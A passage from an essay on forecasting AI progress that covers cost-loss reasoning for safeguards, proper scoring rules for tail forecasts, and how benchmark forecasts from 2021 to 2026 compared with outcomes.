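At the specimen's central figure of 9.5%, buying saves 9.5 on average and costs 3. If the forecaster had reported only the range in the second table, 1% to 14%, the buyer could not have decided from that alone. At 1% she would lose 2 on average by buying, and at 14% she would gain 11. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, buying is worthwhile on average if she gives the 14% end more than 2/13 of the weight, or about 15%.

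The share of the loss that the safeguard would avert and the size of the loss are often as uncertain as the forecast. If the safeguard would avert only 40% of the loss, the break-even probability rises from 3% to 7.5%. If the loss would ruin the buyer, she should treat it as larger than its money value, which lowers the break-even probability.

She may also be able to pay in stages. Suppose she can spend 0.5 now on preparation and the remaining 2.5 only if a warning sign appears. The sign appears in time in 80% of cases where the milestone is coming, and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where it isn't.

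| Choice | Average total cost if the chance is 1% | Average total cost if the chance is 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Buy the safeguard now | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Prepare, then finish on a warning | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Preparing in stages is close to the best choice at both ends of the range, so the buyer doesn't have to settle on a single probability. This calculation supports the advice of Sarma and colleagues to build "adaptive capacity" and agree in advance on what would prompt a reassessment. They suggest watching for AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or for AI doing more than half of AI research.

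The staged plan's advantage depends on the warning arriving in time. If it arrives early enough in only 30% of cases, the staged plan costs 10.6 at the 14% end, more than three times as much as buying now. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that under the shortest timelines there may be no time to watch and respond. They also warn against automatic triggers, since AI has passed many supposed thresholds without any dramatic change in policy. A buyer who expects people to argue over the warning should assume that the chance of getting it in time is well below 80%.

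### Scenarios instead of probabilities

Sarma and colleagues argue for planning with scenarios partly because many good preparations do not depend on a date. A government that can test AI systems, track their capabilities and coordinate with other countries will benefit whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. They want other policies to respond to events, with security measures tied to capabilities that developers have demonstrated and help for displaced workers tied to job losses that have begun, although governments must set up the systems for delivering that help in advance. Only policies that make sense on one timeline but not another, such as strict safety rules aimed at the next two years, need a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

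Planners can also test a plan against scenarios without agreeing on their odds, even if some put the chance at 5% and others at 50%. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't come in 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback.

Planners who set probabilities aside tend to need them again when they have to spend money. Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared costs far more than preparing too early. This advice applies the cost-loss rule but leaves out the probability. If preparing costs 3 and prevents a loss of 100, but the chance of a short timeline is only 0.1%, preparing saves just 0.1 on average. With these figures, the advice is sound only for someone who puts that chance above 3%, and calling a timeline "plausible" leaves that judgement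 unstated. They also set out the objection that this asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution, and that money spent on speculative scenarios cannot be spent on present problems. Planners need at least a rough probability to decide how much precaution is worth paying for.

Scenario planning hides a judgement about whether an outcome is likely enough to act on, but that judgement is often easy. A planner who puts the chance of losing 100 at 5% and one who puts it at 40% will both pay 3 to prevent the loss, so making them agree on a probability first would waste their time. The probability matters if the safeguard costs 20, because they will then disagree about whether to buy it.

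A planner can work out the break-even probability of each preparation before she looks at any forecast. If the forecast range is 1% to 14%, she can buy every preparation that breaks even below 1% and reject every one that breaks even above 14%. She needs a more precise forecast, or a cheaper first stage, only for the preparations in between.

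## Scoring tail forecasts

Someone who buys a safeguard because of a forecaster's 9.5% forecast will want to know how good that forecaster's earlier probabilities were. A scoring rule measures this by giving each forecast a penalty based on the outcome, so lower scores are better.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects the smallest penalty when she reports the probability she believes. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), is proper. Without the squaring, it would be improper. A forecaster who believes an event in the fast tail has a 10% chance and reports p would expect a gap of 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × p. This is smallest when p is zero, so she would expect a better score if she left the fast tail out of her forecast.

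### Scoring a quantile

Pinball loss scores a single quantile. If q is the forecaster's quantile for probability τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − q) when y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below it.

Suppose a forecaster gives 40 as her 90% quantile for a benchmark score, and the best system reaches 90. Her loss is 0.9 × 50, or 45. A forecaster who gave 95 has a loss of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5.

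The lower quantile can be the better forecast. If the benchmark had reached only 35, the quantile of 40 would have had a loss of 0.5 and the quantile of 95 a loss of 6. Over ten such questions, nine ending at 35 and one at 90, always forecasting 40 gives a total loss of 49.5, even with the large miss on the question that ends at 90, while always forecasting 95 gives 54.5.

The rule is proper because its two penalties balance at the τ quantile. Raising q by one unit adds 1 − τ to the loss if the outcome is below q and subtracts τ if it is above. These changes cancel on average when the probability of an outcome below q is τ, which is what makes q the τ quantile. For a low quantile of an arrival date, the heavier penalty applies when the milestone arrives before q. Ann's 10% quantile was 3.2 years and Ben's was 1.7. If the milestone arrives after one year, her loss is 2.0 and his is 0.6.

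### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. For a forecast with cumulative distribution F and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles. The result is in the units of the outcome, so a forecast of a date gets a score in years.

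The log score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density and y is the outcome. It depends only on the density the forecaster gave to that outcome.

| Milestone arrives after | CRPS, Ann | CRPS, Ben | Log score, Ann | Log score, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.92 | 3.76 | 6.65 | 2.52 |
| 2 years | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.33 | 2.22 |
| 6 years | 0.72 | 1.60 | 2.02 | 2.71 |
| 15 years | 6.56 | 5.12 | 4.61 | 4.05 |

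If the milestone arrives after two years, Ann and Ben get the same CRPS, although he gave a 13.6% chance of arrival by then and she gave 1.4%. Ben's early probability improves his score, but the 20- and 30-year waits he also thought possible worsen it. If both forecasts are scored on the logarithm of the wait, the long waits count for less and Ben gets the better (lower) CRPS, 0.67 to Ann's 0.82. Ben gets the better log score on either scale.

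The scale also matters when an analyst averages scores over several questions because, as Ólafsdóttir and colleagues explain, the CRPS gives more weight to questions with more uncertain outcomes. A milestone with a forecast ten times as wide in years will count about ten times as much, so a few distant milestones can dominate the average. The log score does not have this problem, but it needs a density, and many forecasters state only a few quantiles. If an analyst fits a curve to those quantiles, the log score of an extreme outcome depends mostly on the choice of curve. The log score is also infinite if the forecaster gave the outcome zero density.

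A separate test of calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value is F(y), the probability that the forecaster gave to outcomes no higher than the one that occurred. For an arrival at two years, it is 0.014 for Ann and 0.136 for Ben. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts were too narrow, and too many in the middle mean they were too wide.

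### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to examine forecasts after a disaster. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public before a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use the case to show that judging forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred makes always predicting disaster a good strategy.

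They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that together follow a standard normal distribution. Each outcome is drawn from a distribution with its own mean. The "perfect" forecaster knows that mean and the correct spread around it. The "unconditional" forecaster ignores the mean and always forecasts the overall distribution. The "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to the mean of every forecast.

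| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist is by far the worst. On the largest 5% alone, he comes first.

Scoring only the extreme outcomes has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. A forecaster who believes the density is g(y) then minimises her expected penalty by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × g(y) instead of g(y). For example, if a judge will score Ben only if the milestone arrives within two years, his best report gives a 100% chance of arrival within two years, even though he believes the chance is 13.6%.

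Lerch and colleagues also found that judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes is most misleading when outcomes are hard to predict. When the perfect forecaster had good enough information, she scored best even on the extremes. Unusually fast AI progress is very hard to predict, so if transformative AI arrives early, having predicted it will be weak evidence of skill. A judge also needs to know how many other early dates the same person predicted.

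Choosing which questions to score based on the forecasts can also let developers game the comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing how well two systems, A and B, forecast rain of at least 20 mm. If the agency scores only the hours when either system forecasts that much, B's developers can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that number to beat A's. If it scores only the hours when A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can stay at 19.9 mm to avoid the comparison. An organiser of AI forecasts can prevent this by fixing the questions before anyone answers them and scoring all of them.

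### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

A judge who cares most about extremes can put the weight inside the CRPS:

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here w depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome. Every case counts, including those in which nothing extreme happened, so a false alarm still worsens the score. The score at each threshold is an ordinary Brier score, which is proper, and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper. The last column of the table uses a weight of 1 above 1.64, the level that only the largest 5% of outcomes exceed, and 0 below it. The perfect forecaster again ranks first, and the extremist ranks last.

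For an arrival date, the weight can be 1 for the first two years and 0 afterwards. A judge can then compute the score after two years even if the milestone has not arrived. Without an arrival by then, Ann scores 0.00003 years and Ben scores 0.008. If the milestone had arrived after one year, Ann would have scored 0.99 and Ben 0.84. Two years without an arrival favour Ann, but only by about a twentieth as much as the early arrival would have favoured Ben.

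Weighting can reveal differences that an ordinary score misses. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) cites a comparison of meteorologists' temperature forecasts with automated ones. Ordinary squared error showed no significant difference, but a threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

But weighting does not extract more information from a small sample. When Lerch and colleagues tested a bell curve against a similar distribution with fatter tails, the unweighted log score was often better than the weighted scores at identifying the right one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma partly explains this. If one of two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test compares their densities at all the observed outcomes, as the log score does. So a judge should weight the thresholds that matter to the buyer, but shouldn't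 expect this to make up for a shortage of cases.

### What average scores cannot detect

Even with unlimited data, an average score can miss some properties of the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper scoring rule, under mild technical conditions. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports the mixture

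(1 − λ) × G + λ × H,

with a small weight λ on H. H still determines the far tail, yet the difference between the forecast's expected score and that of G shrinks to zero as λ does.

Under the log score, for example, the mixture's penalty can exceed the true forecast's by at most −ln(1 − λ), because the mixture's density is at least 1 − λ times the true density everywhere. With a λ of 0.1%, a forecaster could have the wrong kind of tail altogether and receive a penalty at most about 0.001 larger than the true forecast's.

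Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already shown this for the weighted CRPS. They also give a formula for the CRPS when the outcome and the forecast both follow a generalised Pareto distribution. In one of their cases, the true 99% quantile is 5.8 and a perfect forecast has an average CRPS of 0.58. By their formula, forecasts that put that quantile at 15.1 and at 1.5 both score 0.79. The score correctly rates both as poor, but it doesn't show which one overestimates the danger and which underestimates it, which a planner would want to know.

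Changing the weights doesn't solve this problem, and it can change which forecaster scores better. In one simulation, two flawed forecasters swapped ranks once the threshold passed the 96% quantile, so either could have come out ahead by choosing the threshold. The person who will use the forecasts should choose the threshold in advance.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues think the critics draw too strong a conclusion. They note that the same construction works for an ordinary property such as the variance, because adding a very wide distribution with a tiny weight changes the variance enormously but barely changes the score, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for ordinary forecasts. A score can test only the part of the distribution that the data have reached, and within that part it works as well for yearly maxima or exceedances of a high threshold as for anything else.

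Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem concerns properties of the limiting tail, such as the number ξ that sets how slowly it thins out. They note that high quantiles are easier to score. A planner with a two-year deadline needs the probability that transformative AI arrives within two years, not ξ. The Brier score can test that probability, but the main obstacle is having too few cases to score.

### How little a rare event teaches

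Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%.

| | Brier score, 0.1% | Brier score, 1% | Log score, 0.1% | Log score, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Event happens | 0.998 | 0.980 | 6.91 | 4.61 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% probability and another gives it 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, as both expect, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001, even though the tenfold difference between their forecasts could easily decide whether to buy a safeguard. One occurrence favours the 1% forecast by a factor of ten, while one non-occurrence favours the 0.1% forecast by a factor of only 1.009, so it takes about 250 non-occurrences to cancel one occurrence.

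A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to show that a stated probability is too low. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true rate. For a one-sided test that wrongly rejects a sound forecaster 5% of the time and catches the unsound one 80% of the time, the number of independent cases is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

| Stated probability | True rate | Independent cases needed |
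|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 29 |
| 5% | 10% | 150 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

In every row the forecaster understates the risk by half, but proving this takes longer when the event is rarer. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also notes that rare events can need large samples even when a suitable score exists.

Weather forecasters can collect large samples for scoring tail forecasts. Loveday and Hertneky compared an AI weather model with a physics-based one on six-hour rainfall beyond the 99% and 99.9% quantiles. They checked 973 daily runs of each model against weather stations across the contiguous United States. Someone forecasting AI progress might collect a few dozen resolved questions a year, and most of those will not concern the tail.

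#### Correlated outcomes

The numbers in the table assume that the cases are independent. AI forecasts seldom are, because a training method that improves coding will often improve mathematics too, and a delay in building data centres will hold back every benchmark at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n outcomes carry as much information about their common rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

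independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 150 outcomes are worth 150/45.7, or about three. Adding questions hardly helps, since the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 150 outcomes to the equivalent of 60.

Benchmark results from the same year share many causes, so if fifty benchmarks all pass a forecaster's 95% quantiles in one year, that may be one surprise rather than fifty. For the same reason, a year in which none of them do is weak evidence that the quantiles were right. Scoring forecasts over more years helps more than adding benchmarks in the same year, because different years share fewer causes.

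### What forecasters can still check

The middle of a distribution is much easier to test than its tail. If a forecaster's 80% intervals really miss 40% of outcomes, 29 independent questions are enough to show it with the same test. Short-term questions work well for this, such as what the longest time horizon published by METR will be by the end of the year, or what the top score on a benchmark will be in a few months. Anyone who forecasts transformative AI can attach a set of these questions to the forecast, chosen so that the same model produces the short-term and long-term answers.

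A forecaster can reach 80% coverage without skill by giving absurdly wide intervals four times out of five and absurdly narrow ones the rest of the time. Pinball losses at the two ends of the interval penalize this, because they grow with unnecessary width. If a forecaster has revised the same forecast several times, the direction of the revisions provides a further test.

With more data, analysts can examine the tail directly. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) propose two checks for outcomes above a high threshold. One is the occurrence ratio, the number of outcomes that passed the threshold divided by the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave to passing it. If she gave an average probability of 2% on 200 questions, she expected four outcomes to pass. If nine did, the ratio would be 2.25, a sign that her probabilities were too low.

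The other check measures how far past the threshold those outcomes went. Suppose a forecaster gave a 25% chance that a time horizon would exceed 14 hours and a 5% chance that it would exceed 30, and it came out at 30. Her forecast implied that a horizon past 14 hours had an 80% chance (1 − 5/25) of being 30 hours or less. If she is well calibrated, these percentages should spread evenly between 0 and 100% over many exceedances. Both checks are needed because a forecaster can be right about how often outcomes pass the threshold and still underestimate how far they go. Thresholds high enough to count as the tail will leave few outcomes to check.

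Checking whether forecasts are coherent doesn't require knowing any outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and a 4% chance that it arrives by the end of 2029. These forecasts are incoherent because an arrival by 2028 is also an arrival by 2029, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. Changing both to 5% would improve her total Brier score whether or not the milestone arrives by either date.

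| Outcome | Total Brier score, 6% and 4% | Total Brier score, 5% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No arrival by the end of 2029 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 |
| Arrival during 2029 | 0.9252 | 0.9050 |
| Arrival by the end of 2028 | 1.8052 | 1.8050 |

Forecasts of levels and dates can also contradict each other, and conditional forecasts can fail to average to the overall one. These contradictions are easy to find and fix, but fixing them doesn't make the forecast accurate, since 0.1% and 0.2% would be just as coherent as 5% and 10%.

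#### Why a good record does not certify the far tail

Allen and colleagues prove that a forecaster can pass the ordinary PIT check and still be badly calibrated in the tail. In one of their examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster spreads her probability evenly from 0 to 2 half the time, and from −1 to 1 the other half. Her PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in the first case and between 0.5 and 1 in the second. Combined, they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so she passes the check, and her 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes. Yet in half of her forecasts she gives a 50% chance to outcomes above 1, which never happen.

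That forecaster's errors at least repeat, so someone who checked the exceedances would find them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes adding a penalty for tail errors when training a forecasting model, but this method also needs past extremes to learn from. In AI forecasts, the far tail usually depends on a mechanism that the near questions hardly test.

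The steady-trend and feedback models described earlier give a milestone a 0.1% and a 30% chance of arriving within two years. A forecaster who gives the feedback model a 10% probability therefore puts the two-year chance at 3.1%, while one who gives it 1% puts the chance at 0.4%. Suppose that on a typical question about the next few months, the steady-trend model implies a 50% chance and the feedback model implies 60%. The forecasters will then answer 51% and 50.1%. Even if 60% of those events happen, as the feedback model predicts, their average Brier scores will be 0.248 and 0.250.

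## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Since 2021, forecasters have published enough short-range predictions about AI for others to check. Most are for benchmark scores one to three years ahead. An outcome above a forecast's median is weak evidence of an error, and one outside its 90% interval is much stronger evidence.

### Outcomes in the far tail

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had built the MATH benchmark, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

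| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Maths contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3%, in the far upper tail |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate | 57.1% | About 68%, in the far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher, but within the plausible range |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to mislead | 70.4% | Somewhat lower, but within the plausible range |

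The best MATH score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%. On the logit scale, forecasters expected a gain of 0.67 in the first year, but the actual gain was 2.61, almost four times as much. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. Google published the result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question resolved, so a delay of one day would have made the forecast look much better.

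Hypermind's software caused part of the error by limiting how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95% quantile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, for a MATH forecast with no limit on its width. They put a score of 50.3% at about the 75% quantile for 2026, four years later.

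A year later, Hypermind's forecasters missed again on one benchmark. The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, which was inside their range, but the MMLU result was far outside it. Other forecasters had not considered such a result unusual. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the two results fell at the 41% and 66% quantiles of forecasts Steinhardt had registered in July 2022, and forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were similar. Hypermind's forecasters had a month more information than Steinhardt, who had publicly warned that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low because combining two published methods should already give about 74.2%. At least some of the surprise therefore came from careless forecasting rather than an unforeseeable advance.

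The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022, is a longer test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

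| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the probabilities that AI would do at least as well as it did, a calibrated forecaster's should average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. A central 90% interval leaves a 5% probability of a higher result, so only the Olympiad result fell outside the superforecasters' intervals, and none fell outside the experts'. With 80% intervals, three of the four results fell outside the superforecasters' and one outside the experts'.

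The superforecasters' first-round forecasts were far worse. Their 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and AI passed that by June 2023. They had not anticipated Minerva, but raised their forecast in later rounds after learning about it. Some of the experts may have heard about Minerva before the first deadline.

The same people expected too much progress in climate technology, so a general habit of expecting little change doesn't explain these misses. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts thought $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

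The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. Using the group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but there was no such evidence for the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favours simple rules. On AI questions alone, Metaculus found that its own pooled forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines.

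### A year when the intervals held

Forecasters did much better in AI Digest's survey about 2025. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each answer, and 35% to 39% gave a valid one.

| Question, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
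|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
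| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

About 81% of the intervals on the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. Including the last two questions lowers the figure to 77%. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, so the 86% probably applies to the lower score.

On Cybench, progress beat the median forecast by 20 points, but 70% of the intervals included the result. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on hacking tasks for fear of scrutiny. Revenue was the clearest miss, with 42% of the intervals failing to include it. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected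 revenue to only double or triple in a year, and it rose 4.8 times. Tripling from the correct start would have given just $19.2 billion.

This result is good, but it rests on only seven outcomes. The table covers 906 intervals, and one different outcome would have changed more than a hundred of them from hits to misses. The FrontierMath median was also accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10% above it afterwards, and the combined median fell between the two.

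Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models during 2025. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Their average Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill, but the 30% forecast is consistent with other evidence, cited by Epoch AI, that superforecasters and biologists badly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology.

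### Forecasts overtaken before their deadlines

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked for quartiles, so most of its results can show only whether an outcome fell outside a 50% range. Murphy and colleagues published the panel's FrontierMath forecasts from summer 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel that August, compared these and other LEAP forecasts with later results. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September 2026.

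| Deadline | Median expert's 25% quantile | Median | 75% quantile | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | About 41%, just inside |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 70% | 94%, above the range |
| End of 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 94%, just above the range |

Forecasters were predicting the highest score reached by each date, so the outcomes for 2027 and 2030 can only rise. Even the 2025 result was above the public's 50% range, which ended at 35%. The 2027 and 2030 misses come from the same run of progress. Without a 95% quantile from the experts, readers can't tell whether they thought a score of 94% by 2027 was unlikely or nearly impossible.

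LEAP's forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, went out of date even faster. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025. Both scores are far above the median forecast for 2026, but the institute's post gives no interval for this question.

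The test also had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a commenter on the post noted. Earlier leading models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Five successes in 15 are compatible with an underlying success rate from 12% to 62%. Because the question counts the best score by any model, one model's lucky result can also raise the score that counts.

Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon have been closer. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, slightly below the medians of experts and superforecasters. METR's May measurement of Claude Mythos Preview was already just above the public's median but below the other two. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and considers that on track. METR changed its task suite in November, so an end-of-year figure may not measure quite what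 the panel forecast.

The largest gap between forecast and outcome may turn out to be in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, who were more optimistic but disagreed widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, but a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. OpenAI claimed a solution to one such problem in September 2026. If the solution holds up, which could take several years to check, it will have come less than two years after the survey in which the median researcher expected a wait of about 29. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

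Predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters differed almost as widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. The July 2026 parity result in the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports a date close to Cowen's, though Good Judgment disputes the comparison.

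Checking forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look more prone to underestimating AI progress than they were. If a score passes a 2030 forecast in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Questions about dates have the same bias. The tournament's Olympiad question was settled when AI won an early gold medal. If AI had still not won one, the question would be open, and forecasters who had expected a medal in 2035 would not yet have been wrong. The fairest evidence therefore comes from questions with fixed deadlines that have passed, such as those in Steinhardt's contest and the 2025 survey.

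### Revenue, work and the wider economy

AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecast for a second year. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, and that it was already $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Both forecasts are single central figures, so these comparisons don't show whether the outcome fell outside any forecaster's interval. But Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

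An outdated baseline largely explains a smaller miss, on how much people use AI at work. Most LEAP forecasters expected generative AI to assist 4% of US working hours by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But the panel had started from a baseline of 2% instead of 4.1%. Although their forecast was too low, they overestimated growth, expecting use to double when it rose by about 40%.

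Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. They deserve only modest credit for this, because people who thought AI was useless and people who expected enormous effects in 2030 would both have made the same forecast.

### Forecasts that proved too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the leaders of AI companies have been the main exception. Todd thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well. That rule is based on short-range predictions, and it isn't clear that it applies to long-range ones. Murphy and colleagues report that company leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a period that has not yet ended.

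Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, although revenue has been higher. Todd, citing the AI Futures Project's own tracking, puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places 24 months after its publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. The scenario's creators expected some delay, since their median forecasts were later than its dates.

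Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI achieved, and expected three times as much public concern as there was. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had predicted in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly pass 50% that year. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "No", although AI passed that level within nine months of the deadline. Open Philanthropy (2023) describes an analysis of 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

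### What the misses imply for the fast tail

These results contain far fewer separate surprises than questions. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the tournament, and FrontierMath appears in both the 2025 survey and LEAP. If the tournament's four AI results were independent, superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 3-in-100,000 chance of all four happening. If one underlying advance produced all four, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. A 3-in-100,000 outcome would discredit the forecasts, but even a sound forecaster will occasionally see a 2.3% outcome occur.

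Two model releases that sharply raised benchmark scores account for much of the record. Minerva raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in 2022, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% at the end of 2024, or 19% in Epoch AI's own testing. On the logit scale, these are gains of 2.6 for Minerva and 2.4 to 2.7 for o3. The tournament's two rounds and the 2025 survey both suggest that forecasts tended to fail when made just before a jump and did better when made just after one. LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts are an exception, since the panel made them after o3 and the score still exceeded them.

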